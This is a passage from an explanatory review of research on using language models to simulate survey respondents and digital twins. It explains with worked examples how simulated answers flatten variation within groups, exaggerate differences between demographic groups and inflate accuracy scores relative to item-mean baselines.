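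*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) confirmed the gap on six models, including GPT-4.1 and the recent DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tests used American political questions, preferences for books, and survey questions from 26 countries. The average normalised entropy of the human answers was 0.75. The models' token probabilities were much too concentrated, at 0.32, and their stated percentages were slightly too even, at 0.85.

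The two readouts also often disagree about the most popular answer. When Liu and colleagues asked three open models to answer as typical respondents from particular countries, the top answer differed between readouts on 37% of World Values Survey questions. Neither readout was clearly better at identifying the group's real top answer. Stated percentages are better almost only at matching the shape of the distribution, and even a close match can mislead. Only one of 66 countries and regions matched OLMo-3.1-32B's stated percentages better than Mongolia did, although the model's training text contained almost no Mongolian. Mongolian answers happen to be spread almost evenly across the options, and stated percentages tend to be too even, which favours a close match.

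Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions. This mixture agrees with the model's own top answer 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for stated percentages alone, and its entropy of 0.73 is very close to the human figure. But the share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution rises from 28.8% to 33.8%. The mixture is useful for predicting what a deployed model will output, but the stated percentages are still a closer estimate of what a group thinks.

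The obvious way to get more varied answers from a language model is to raise the sampling temperature, T, which changes each probability *p* to a value proportional to *p*^(1/T). A 90–10 split becomes about 83–17 at a temperature of 1.4 and 75–25 at 2. Raising the temperature never changes the order of the options, and it flattens the distribution of answers both on questions where people agree and on those where they don't.

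In free text, raising the temperature affects the choice of every word, so errors accumulate. Wang and colleagues tried temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 with GPT-4. At 1.4, the answers contained as many unusual words and word pairs as the human answers, but only because they had become partly nonsense. They were still less diverse than the human answers on the other three measures. Multiple-choice answers avoid the nonsense but still fit the human answers poorly. Liu and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1 on American opinion questions imply that raising the temperature from 0 to 2 reduced the share of misplaced answers from about 61% to 47%.

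Asking for the percentages repeatedly does not help much either. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models how likely a described traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's top destinations settled quickly over up to 20 repetitions, but the models disagreed with each other. Even different sizes of Llama had different top fives at least four-fifths of the time, and switching between them changed the distribution more than changing the traveller's demographics or the season did. Stable percentages therefore show that a model's output is reproducible, but they do not establish that travellers have those preferences.

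### Random draws and differences between people

Even a readout with the right spread can have the wrong kind of variation. Real people in the same demographic group differ partly because they hold different lasting views and partly because each person's answers vary a little from day to day. Repeated draws from one profile contain only the second kind.

In the minimum-wage example, the standard deviation within each group was 25, a variance of 625. Suppose 400 of this comes from lasting differences between people and 225 from day-to-day variation. A researcher questions the same 1,000 members of one group on four occasions. For comparison, the researcher also draws 1,000 simulated answers from the group's exact distribution on each occasion.

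| | Standard deviation, one occasion | Correlation between two occasions | Standard deviation of each person's four-occasion average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 25 | 0.64 | 21.4 |
| Independent draws | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |

On any single occasion the two samples look the same. Over many repetitions, the simulated respondents show no views of their own, and each one's average answer converges on the group's average. If supporters of a higher minimum wage also tend to support rent control, independent draws for the two questions will also lose whatever part of that association exists within the group.

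Variation within a group matters for studies that follow simulated respondents over time. In *LLM Survey Framework* (2026), Goldfayn-Frank lists fixed profiles among the strengths of a method by Wu, Xi and Xie, because using the same simulated respondents across treatments and dates reduces noise. A fixed profile holds the demographics constant but not anything it leaves out, so two answers drawn from it can differ as much as those of two people who fit the same description.

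A researcher can make a simulated respondent more consistent by keeping its earlier answers in the prompt. A respondent that has supported a higher minimum wage will then probably support rent control too, and the correlation between answers to the two questions can reappear. But the first answer was a random draw, so the set of views does not match any particular person in the human sample.

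## Too little variation within groups, too much difference between them

Comparisons with real surveys have found stereotyping as well as flattening. Stereotyping means that simulated answers depend more strongly on demographics than real answers do. Flattening narrows the total spread of answers and stereotyping widens it, so a silicon sample can have both faults and still look much like the real survey.

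### An early test with ChatGPT

In their 2024 comparison, Bisbee and colleagues mainly used ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo as it was in 2023. They took profiles from 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. Each profile gave the person's age, gender, race, education, income, marital status, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. For every real respondent, the model produced thirty sets of answers to "feeling thermometer" questions, which ask people to rate how warmly they feel towards a group, such as Muslims or the Republican Party, from 0 to 100.

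The simulated averages were fairly accurate. All of them fell within one standard deviation of the human average, though this is a lenient standard because a standard deviation on these questions is roughly 20 points. The order of the groups from coldest to warmest was also largely right. On some questions, however, the simulated answers varied far less than the real ones, especially on those about racial or religious groups. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were too extreme in a similar way. These errors amounted to 10 to 20 points, but averaging over both parties hid them.

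A sample-size calculation shows what the two faults do together. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether Americans' ratings of their own party and the other party have moved further apart since 2012, when the average gap was 47.4 points. The number of people needed is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation of the gap / change in the gap)²

In the real data, the gap grew by 7.8 points between 2016 and 2020, with a standard deviation of 31.4. In the simulated data, it grew by 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of only 16.1. To have a 99% chance of detecting the change, a researcher would need about 300 people based on the real data but only 33 based on the simulated data, so a study planned with ChatGPT's answers would have been far too small.

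Bisbee and colleagues also ran regressions to estimate how each characteristic in the profile relates to warmth when the others are held constant. In the simulated answers, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those, or about 15% of all coefficients, had the opposite sign. With thousands of respondents even a small difference can be significant, so some of the 48% may have been only slightly off. The reversals are more serious, although some probably involve effects close to zero.

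Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) observe that later research has generally cited this study as an example of language models' success, but the model succeeded only on the averages. Although ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, tests of much newer models have found the same two faults.

### Groups that look nearly unanimous

In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) looked for flattening in small, precisely defined groups. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without thinking.) They used two questions from the 2020 election survey, on when abortion should be legal and what to do with unauthorized immigrants. They divided the survey's respondents into 395 groups by combination of sex, race, education and religion. They then gave a profile of each group to GPT-4 (June 2023 version) and to the 8, 70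 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and read the answers from each model's token probabilities.

Their measure of disagreement is the variation ratio:

variation ratio = 1 − share of the group that gives its most common answer

A group in which 60% choose the same option has a variation ratio of 0.4. Li and colleagues counted the groups with a ratio below 0.05, in which more than 95% agree.

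| | Near-unanimous groups, abortion | Near-unanimous groups, immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | almost all |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | almost all |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | almost all |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | fewer than the larger models |

The survey figure for abortion overstates agreement within groups. It comes from 6,475 people in 395 groups, an average of 16 per group, and a group with only one respondent is always unanimous. Li and colleagues' other figures suggest that the effect is large. When every group counts equally, two answers drawn at random from the same group's distribution match 70% of the time on abortion. With the survey's weights, which give larger groups more influence, they match only 44% of the time. Larger real groups are therefore much more divided than the first row of the table implies. The two smaller Llama models seem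 to have about the right amount of disagreement on abortion when compared with the survey figure, but they may be understating it too.

The paper also shows why accuracy is a poor guide to flattening. Li and colleagues define accuracy as the chance that a real answer and a simulated one, both drawn at random for the same group, match. By the weighted figures, a model that reproduced every group's distribution perfectly would score 44% on abortion. GPT-4 scored 49%, and a rule that always picks the group's most common answer would score 56%. On immigration, the three figures are 45%, 55% and 59%. Flattening raises this kind of score, so GPT-4 scored higher than a perfect simulation would because its answers varied too little within groups.

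### Detailed profiles that do not add up

In a real survey, results for small groups always add up to the results for larger ones. If women are divided into groups g, then for any answer

share of women giving it = Σ (share of group g giving it) × (group g's share of all women)

Li and colleagues call this structural consistency. To test for it, they asked each model about people described only by sex, then added race, education and religion one at a time, and combined the answers for the detailed groups in their real proportions.

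On abortion, every model's combined answers for subgroups differed from its answers for the group as a whole. With three or fewer variables in the profile, the most common answer from GPT-4 and from the largest Llama was that a woman should always be able to get an abortion. With all four, the combined answers favoured allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. About half of the survey's respondents had chosen the first option and 23% the second. GPT-4's accuracy for women as a whole fell from about 0.5 with the one-word profile to about 0.35 with the detailed ones.

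Religion was the last variable added to the profile, so these models probably gave it far too much influence over views on abortion. A researcher who checked GPT-4 against the survey using sex alone would have found a reasonable match and might then have trusted the more detailed profiles, which matched it less well.

The immigration answers added up much better, but mainly because the models gave nearly every group the same answer, and answers that didn't depend on the profile at all would add up perfectly.

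### The stereotyping index

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured stereotyping most directly, in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They compared four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) with two surveys. They used ten questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running study of American attitudes, with answers from 2016 to 2024, and sixteen questions from the World Values Survey, with answers from 63 countries. The models answered each question on behalf of about 100 real respondents. The researchers prompted them for a single answer and, separately, for the probability of every option.

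For each question and each demographic variable, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the variance that lies between groups:

η² = between-group variance / total variance

In the minimum-wage example it is 0.14. The stereotyping index is the simulated value minus the human one:

Δη² = η²(model) − η²(human)

It is zero if group membership matters as much in the simulated answers as in the real ones, and positive if it matters more.

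The largest errors involved political views, which the GSS records in seven categories from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Political views explained about 10% of the variance in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variance in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the real variance and up to 67% of the simulated variance. Among real Americans, the share with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across the seven categories.

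These are extreme cases. The median index ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 on the GSS, depending on the model and prompt, and from 0.03 to 0.14 on the World Values Survey, excluding one configuration whose output was mostly unusable. The GSS medians rest on only three questions, about happiness, gender roles and banks, because the index works only for answers that run in order from low to high. Cramér's V, a second measure of association, also works for unordered answers and covers all ten questions. For Sonnet 4.6, it was significantly too high in 22 of 40 combinations of question and variable.

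Small samples also push η² upwards. If k groups do not differ at all, the expected η² in a sample of n people is

(k − 1) / (n − 1)

With seven political categories and 100 respondents, this bias is about 0.06, as large as several of the medians. Chen and colleagues estimated the human values from the full surveys, where the bias is negligible, so part of the typical index may be due to chance, but chance cannot explain a rise from 1.5% to 67%.

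More capable models did no better. When asked for probabilities, Sonnet 4.6 had a median index of about 0.10 on both surveys and the smaller Haiku 4.5 about 0.06.

### What a simple table of averages can do

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the language models predicted answers better than four methods that don't use one. The simplest always picks the question's most common answer. A "demographic lookup" picks the most common answer among respondents with the same demographics. The other two, a logistic regression and a random forest, use the same demographic variables. All four methods learned from half of the respondents and predicted the other half's answers.

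On the GSS, the lookup was right 58.9% of the time, and the best language model tied it. The logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the lookup was right 38.8% of the time and the best language model 27.7%.

The second gap is partly due to the scoring. Many of these questions have ten-point scales, and a prediction of 7 counts as wrong if the person answered 8. When Chen and colleagues instead measured the distance between the predicted and real answers, the lookup was off by 1.74 points on average and the best language model by 1.83. The comparison also somewhat favors the lookup, which needs thousands of real answers to the same question. Someone who uses a silicon sample to avoid running a survey does not have those answers. The comparison still shows that the profile contained useful information that the models failed to use.

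Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models on ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found a similar failure for groups instead of individuals. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group.

A model can get the direction of every group difference right and still predict group averages less accurately than a rule that ignores groups and always predicts the overall average. Suppose a group's real average is *d* points from the overall average, and the model exaggerates that difference by a factor *k*. The model's error is |*k* − 1| × *d* and the rule's error is *d*, so the model does worse when *k* is more than 2. It also does worse if it gets the direction wrong.

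### Choosing the wrong group

Companies often use simulated respondents to decide which part of a market to target. To test this use, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of each demographic group that answered at the high end of the scale, then compared the gap between the highest and lowest groups in the simulated and real answers. With single answers from Sonnet 4.6, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey.

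The simulated answers put the wrong group highest in 50% of cases on the GSS and 72% on the World Values Survey. These errors do little harm when the real groups hardly differ. Large simulated gaps between groups that actually differ little are more worrying. On the World Values Survey, 28% of cases combined a real gap of at most 10 percentage points with a simulated gap of at least 25, and the figure reached 41% for Haiku 4.5 and Llama 70B. For example, people with different levels of education differ by less than 5 points on whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, but they differed by 74 points in Sonnet's answers.

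Small samples also tend to exaggerate the gap between the highest and lowest of several groups, so the typical inflation is probably somewhat less than these medians suggest. For the education example, the 95% confidence interval is 60 to 86 points, far above the real gap.

### How both faults fit together

Chen and colleagues present their result as the opposite of flattening, by which they mean that a model removes the differences between groups. Flattening in that sense would contradict stereotyping, but a model can easily stereotype groups while also losing the variation within them.

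Suppose a third model, Model C, answers the minimum-wage question with group averages of 30 and 70 and a standard deviation of 10 within each group.

| | Real people | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 50 | 50 |
| Group averages | 40 and 60 | 30 and 70 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 25 | 10 |
| Between-group variance | 100 | 400 |
| Within-group variance | 625 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of all answers | 26.9 | 22.4 |
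| Share of variance explained by group | 14% | 80% |

Model C's answers have 525 points less variance within the groups than real people's answers, and 300 points more between them. The standard deviation of all answers is therefore only about a sixth too low, and the overall average is exactly right. A researcher who compared only these two figures with a real survey could miss that the two groups now barely overlap. If the answers are bell-shaped, a random member of the less favourable group scores higher than a random member of the other group only about 0.23% of the time, compared with 29% among real people.

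In a sample from the less favourable group alone, there is no exaggerated difference between groups to offset the lost variance. The simulated standard deviation is 10 against a real one of 25, and the simulated average is 30 against a real one of 40, though neither error is obvious in the mixed sample.

Model C's stereotyping index is 0.66, close to the worst cases that Chen and colleagues found. Too little variation within groups or too much difference between them can raise the index on its own. With the correct group averages and a standard deviation of 10, group membership would explain 50% of the variance. With the exaggerated averages and the correct standard deviation, it would explain 39%. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a high index alone whether a model has exaggerated the difference between groups, and have to compare the group averages as well.

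*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes simulated answers whose main fault seems to be too little variation within groups. They came close to the average human answer for each profile, with personal values playing an especially strong role, but matched individual people only weakly. They were highly predictable from a few facts in the profile.

The Pew Research Center experiment that Smith describes found both too little variation within groups and too much difference between them. According to Smith's overview, the simulated respondents were digital twins, so these problems are not limited to the shortest profiles.

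### When differences between groups disappear

On multiple-choice questions, a model that always gives a group's most common answer can either exaggerate the difference between two groups or erase it. If 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy, the simulated figures are 100% and 0%, and a 10-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other support it, both simulated figures are 100%, and a 20-point gap disappears. The simulated gap depends on whether the two groups have the same most common answer, not on how much they differ.

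This may be part of why the faults vary by topic. Ratto found that models exaggerated group differences on some topics and compressed them on others, and rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On some questions they erased real differences in people's reported experiences, such as access to services, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Li and colleagues' immigration results also fit this account, since the models chose one option for nearly every group.

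Choosing the most common answer cannot be the whole explanation, though. Chen and colleagues still found a positive stereotyping index when they asked for the probability of every option, which allows minority views to appear in the output, so the model must also misrepresent how the groups differ.

### Attitudes that hang together too tightly

Stereotyping on single questions also distorts how people's answers to different questions are related. Political scientists call the strength of this relationship "constraint". The higher the constraint in a population, the better someone's view on guns predicts their views on taxes and abortion.

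Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, used 52 attitude questions to measure constraint in 28 language models and in the 2024 GSS. They first calculated polychoric correlations, which extend the tetrachoric correlation to questions with more than two ordered answers. One measure of constraint is the share of variance explained by the first principal component, the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation. The other is based on the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 if the attitudes are unrelated and approaches 0 as they become easier to predict from each other.

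Constraint was substantially higher in the simulated answers than in the human ones. Controlling for the profile traits reduced it far more for the models than for people, so the extra constraint came largely from demographics. The simulated answers also overemphasised the main dimension of disagreement and lacked some of the smaller ones.

The minimum-wage example shows how this can happen even if a model correctly reproduces the relation between attitudes within each group. Suppose a second question, about rent control, has the same group averages and standard deviations as the first, and answers to the two questions correlate at 0.2 within each group, both for real people and for Model C.

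| | Real people | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within each group | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correlation in the whole population | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Share of variance on the first principal component | 66% | 92% |
| People above 50 on one question and below 50 on the other | 40% | 4% |

The overall correlation is the total covariance divided by the total variance. For real people that is (100 + 125) / 725, and for Model C it is (400 + 20) / 500. Nearly all of Model C's covariance comes from the difference between the groups, so holding the group constant reduces the correlation from 0.84 to 0.20, compared with 0.31 to 0.20 for real people.

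The last row, which assumes bell-shaped answers, would matter most to a campaign or a pollster. Four in ten real people in this example support one policy and oppose the other. The simulated population contains almost none of them, although their votes are often the hardest to predict.

### Where the spread is right, or too wide

Some results go against the general pattern. Chen and colleagues' simulated distributions came close to the real ones when they asked models for probabilities instead of single answers. They measured the remaining difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. On the GSS, asking for probabilities reduced the divergence from 0.06–0.09 to 0.01–0.02. On the World Values Survey, it fell from 0.27–0.38 to about 0.04 for the models that gave usable probabilities. A researcher who needs only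 the overall split of opinion could reasonably use such a prompt, at least on similar questions. However, the stereotyping index stayed positive, so the simulated answers still depended too much on demographics.

Other methods can produce too much variation. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer as a member of a group. One was a short profile in the prompt. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model trained on posts by members of particular groups, such as Germans who answer questions on one Reddit forum. Williams and colleagues drew 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions for ten groups.

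With the profiles, the model's answers varied even less than without them, and were often reduced to a single option. OpinionGPT's answers were more varied and usually closer to the real distributions, but their variance often exceeded that of human answers. The exceptions were liberals and conservatives, for whom both methods gave too little variation. Some of OpinionGPT's extra variance may be noise, because small models stray from instructions and answer formats more often than large ones.

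The wider spread also did not reproduce the real relationships between answers. Williams and colleagues calculated how average answers to different questions rise and fall together across the ten groups, then correlated the simulated pattern with the real one. The correlation was 0.16 for profiles and 0.09 for OpinionGPT, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. These correlations concern differences between groups, so they don't measure how well the models combine attitudes within one person.

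Simulated answers have been most successful on partisan politics. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the survey company Verasight tried to build the strongest synthetic poll it could, after three largely discouraging studies. It found that synthetic samples can recover the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but fail on almost everything else and within subgroups. Verasight collects answers from real people, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the exception it makes for partisan questions is plausible. When party membership explains 81% of the variance, as in the two-party vote example, a model whose answers depend only on party can overstate that share by at most 19 percentage points. On confidence in banks, where political views explain 1.5%, the same error can account for almost all of the simulated division.

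## Predicting one person, and what a richer profile adds

A model cannot tell apart people whose profiles are identical, so the obvious remedy is to give it more information about each person. A digital twin's profile contains hundreds of one real person's survey answers or the transcript of a long interview with them. Early tests suggested that twins match people's answers almost as well as people do when they answer the same questions again, but a later test on some of the same people found that their twins barely distinguished one person from another. Both results are sound. The tests used different scores, and only the later test's score measures whether a twin resembles its own person more than it resembles anyone else.

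### Interviews and questionnaires as profiles

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. An AI system conducted the interviews by voice, following a fixed script about people's life stories and views on society and adding its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the core GSS questions and a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

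The 2024 version of the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its best-known result is that the twins reproduced people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This "normalised accuracy" is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own, to allow for people not being perfectly consistent.

Park and colleagues have since rewritten the paper and repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. The new version also reports how well a rule that uses no information about the person performs.

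| Source of the predicted answer | GSS answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with a demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Twin with a paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Twin with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing by 79.5 gives a normalised accuracy of about 92% for the best twins and about 75% for the rule that gives everyone the most common answer. A normalised accuracy of 85% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that ignores the person already reaches about 75%. The demographic profile improved on that rule by only about one percentage point, while the interview and the survey answers each improved on it by about ten.

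In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires instead of interviews and published their data. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three rounds, covering demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on biased judgement, and product prices. A fourth round repeated 88 of the questions. Compared with their original answers, people's repeated answers were about 82% accurate. Language-model twins that were not given the answers they were predicting reached about 72%, or 88% of the human figure.

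### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the people in Twin-2K-500. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular news article or apply for a particular job. Each person's digital twin received that person's full record, about 128,000 characters long, and answered the same questions. The main model was the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1.

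| Profile | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (GPT-4.1 with an empty profile) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each outcome, across people, so it rises only if the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. (The empty profile scores slightly above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

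The full record did not make the twins significantly more accurate than 14 demographic facts did. It raised the correlation by about a third, but only to 0.197, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

Peng and colleagues also conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographics. Their evidence is that answers from the full record were closer to answers from the demographic profile (0.132 of the scale apart, on average) than to the people's own answers (0.252). This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two sets of predictions that both stay near the middle of the scale will be close to each other whatever they are based on, and human answers contain noise that can't be predicted. In Toubia and colleagues'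 retest, people's answers differed from their own earlier ones by about 0.18.

The twins did worse on political outcomes and on those where one answer was more socially acceptable, and better on questions about personality and conflict. They also reproduced some famous experiments better than new ones. For example, they strongly tended to stick with the default option in a classic experiment on that effect, but not in a new one. The published results were probably in the model's training text, so testing only on well-known experiments can make twins look better than they are.

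### How a twin can be accurate without telling people apart

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain the conflict by splitting each answer into two parts:

answer = item mean + deviation

The item mean is the average human answer to one survey question, and a person's deviation is how far their answer falls above or below it. If the item mean for the minimum-wage question is 50, someone who answers 80 has a deviation of +30. A model that answers 50 for everyone is off by the size of each person's deviation, so it scores well when most people are fairly close to the average.

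Suppose the answers are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 25, and that every set of twins gets the average right.

| Simulated answers | Correlation with real answers | Average error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for everyone | none | 19.9 | 80.1 |
| Twins with a standard deviation of 25 | 0.2 | 25.2 | 74.8 |
| Twins with a standard deviation of 5 | 0.2 | 19.5 | 80.5 |
| Twins with a standard deviation of 25 | 0.5 | 19.9 | 80.1 |

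A correlation of 0.2 can improve accuracy over the constant answer by less than half a point, and only if the twins' answers barely vary. With a realistic spread, twins need a correlation above 0.5 to beat the constant answer. Twins therefore score higher on accuracy when their answers vary less than real people's do, and accuracy hardly changes with the kind of improvement that Peng and colleagues found when they added the full record.

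Ahn and colleagues propose a score that the item mean cannot raise. Let *z* be person *p*'s answer to question *i* on a 0–100 scale, *ẑ* the model's prediction, and *z̄* the human item mean. Then

de-meaned R² = [Corr(*z*ₚᵢ − *z̄*ᵢ, *ẑ*ₚᵢ − *z̄*ᵢ)]²

where the correlation runs over all pairs of people and questions. The score is 0 if the predicted deviations are unrelated to the real ones and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. Predictions that are too narrow can still get a high score, so it says nothing about spread. Misjudged averages do lower it, though not by much. When Ahn and colleagues subtracted the model's own average from its predictions instead of the human one, GPT-4.1's score on the 19 new studies rose only from 4.44% to 5.70%.

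They applied the score to four public datasets and compared each model's accuracy with an item-mean baseline, which predicts that a person will give the average of other participants' answers to the same question.

| Human answers | Model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.44% |
| Repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.28% |
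| ANES 2016, four attitudes | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210, a collection of social-science experiments | Qwen2.5-14B, with extra training on other experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.83% |

The definition of accuracy differs between datasets, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The baseline is more accurate than the model in every row. By the measure Toubia and colleagues used, the baseline reaches 92.6% of people's retest accuracy and the twins reach 89.0%.

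The baseline needs human answers to the target question, as does the demographic lookup that Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested, so it is not a practical alternative to a twin. But it shows that an accuracy score can reflect little about individuals. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used language models in place of people. They found only six, including the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study, that compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions. None of the six included an item-mean baseline.

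The small association that remains is not due to chance. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned GPT-4.1's predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the de-meaned R² never exceeded 0.036%. The R² also varies by question. In the ANES data, it is 21% for ideology and 19% for party identification but only 0.05% for patriotism. ANES has the best overall score of the datasets because of the first two questions, which are the closest to partisanship.

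### How much of a deviation lasts

A low score could simply mean that people's answers vary a lot from day to day, which no profile can explain. To separate such noise from lasting views, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that people in Twin-2K-500 had answered twice, usually about four weeks apart. They split each deviation further:

deviation = person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The person signal is a person's lasting tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people across all the questions. The person-by-item signal is the remaining lasting part of their answer to a particular question. Noise is the part that changes between the two occasions. The person who answers 80 to the minimum-wage question might have a person signal of +5, a person-by-item signal of +15 and noise of +10.

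| Part of the deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The two lasting parts add up to 61.2%. Ahn and colleagues call this the test–retest ceiling, or retest ceiling for short, because it is the most that any predictor could explain. It equals the correlation between people's deviations on the two occasions. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, the two answers have only the lasting part in common, so

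Corr(first deviation, second deviation) = lasting variance / total variance = 0.612

A person's earlier answer is itself noisy, so it explains only 0.612², or about 37%, of the variance in the later one. The twins explain far less, 5.28%, which is about 9% of the ceiling. Most of the variation they miss was therefore stable over a month, so people's inconsistency cannot explain the low score.

The large person-by-item share suggests why general descriptions help so little. A personality test might show that someone tends to agree with statements of all kinds, but that is relevant only to the 6.4% person share. To predict the 54.8% person-by-item share, the profile needs information relevant to the particular question. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal.

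The model's success also varied greatly with the type of question. On the 10 of 49 questions that asked whether people supported a particular policy, the person-by-item signal made up 55.7% of the variance, and the model explained 13.4 percentage points of it. On 29 questions unrelated to these policies, such as those from classic experiments on judgement, the signal was almost as large, at 49.7%, but the model explained only 0.4 points. The profile included party and ideology, which predict people's views on policies much better than their responses to a gamble or their probability estimates.

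The ceiling applies to these questions over about a month. It would probably be lower over several years, and people who remembered their first answers may have raised it. Participants in the 19 new studies answered each question only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume that the same 61.2% applied there. On that assumption, GPT-4.1 recovered 9% of the person-by-item signal. If only 30% of the variance in those studies were lasting, GPT-4.1 would still have recovered only about a quarter of the signal.

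### From an empty profile to a full record

Ahn and colleagues used the predictions that Peng and colleagues released to measure what each addition to the profile contributes. The model is GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. The last two columns show how much of the variance in people's deviations the model explains through each kind of signal. They are calculated separately and do not add up exactly to the de-meaned R².

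| Profile | De-meaned R² | Person signal | Person-by-item signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.10% | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 14 demographic facts | 2.19% | 0.00 | 3.11 |
| Full record | 4.44% | 1.55 | 4.31 |

The full record doubles the score, so its hundreds of additional answers add only about as much as the 14 demographic facts did. More than half of the improvement comes from the person signal, so much of GPT-4.1's gain came from better predicting who tends to answer high or low in general. At the default temperature, the improvement was smaller, from 2.21% to 3.05%. Newer models with the full record scored between 2.19% (GPT-5) and 3.44% (DeepSeek).

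Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples, made predictions worse in both cases that Ahn and colleagues could check. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. In the new studies, this reduced flattening by raising the spread of the model's answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the extra variation was mostly unrelated to who actually disagreed with whom. The person-by-item signal the model explained fell from 4.31 points to 1.71, and the typical error in its item means grew from 8.6 points to 20.3. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on 500 people's data reduced the signal from 5.67 points to 0.52.

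The SocSci210 results suggest that fine-tuned models learn the particular questions they are trained on, not how to predict people in general. One version of Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on 170 experiments, had a de-meaned R² of 7.57% on those experiments but only 0.73% on 40 others. GPT-4o-mini, without this fine-tuning, scored 1.50% and 1.77% on the same two sets.

Fine-tuning helped in Park and colleagues' study, where the task was easier because the model was trained on other participants' answers to the same GSS questions it later had to predict. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 open model, rose from 69.0% to 75.2% when the profile included interviews and survey answers, which was better than Claude Opus 5.5. The fine-tuned model reached only 62.2% with demographics alone. Training on other people's answers to the target question therefore helps considerably, provided the profile contains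 enough to tell people apart.

### Profiles that are close to the question

Park and colleagues' twins seem to contradict the finding that a model cannot beat an average answer. Twins given both the interview and the survey answers beat the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points. On questions with ordered options, the polychoric correlation between the twins' answers and people's was 0.64. This measure usually runs higher than an ordinary correlation, but 0.64 is still well above 0.2.

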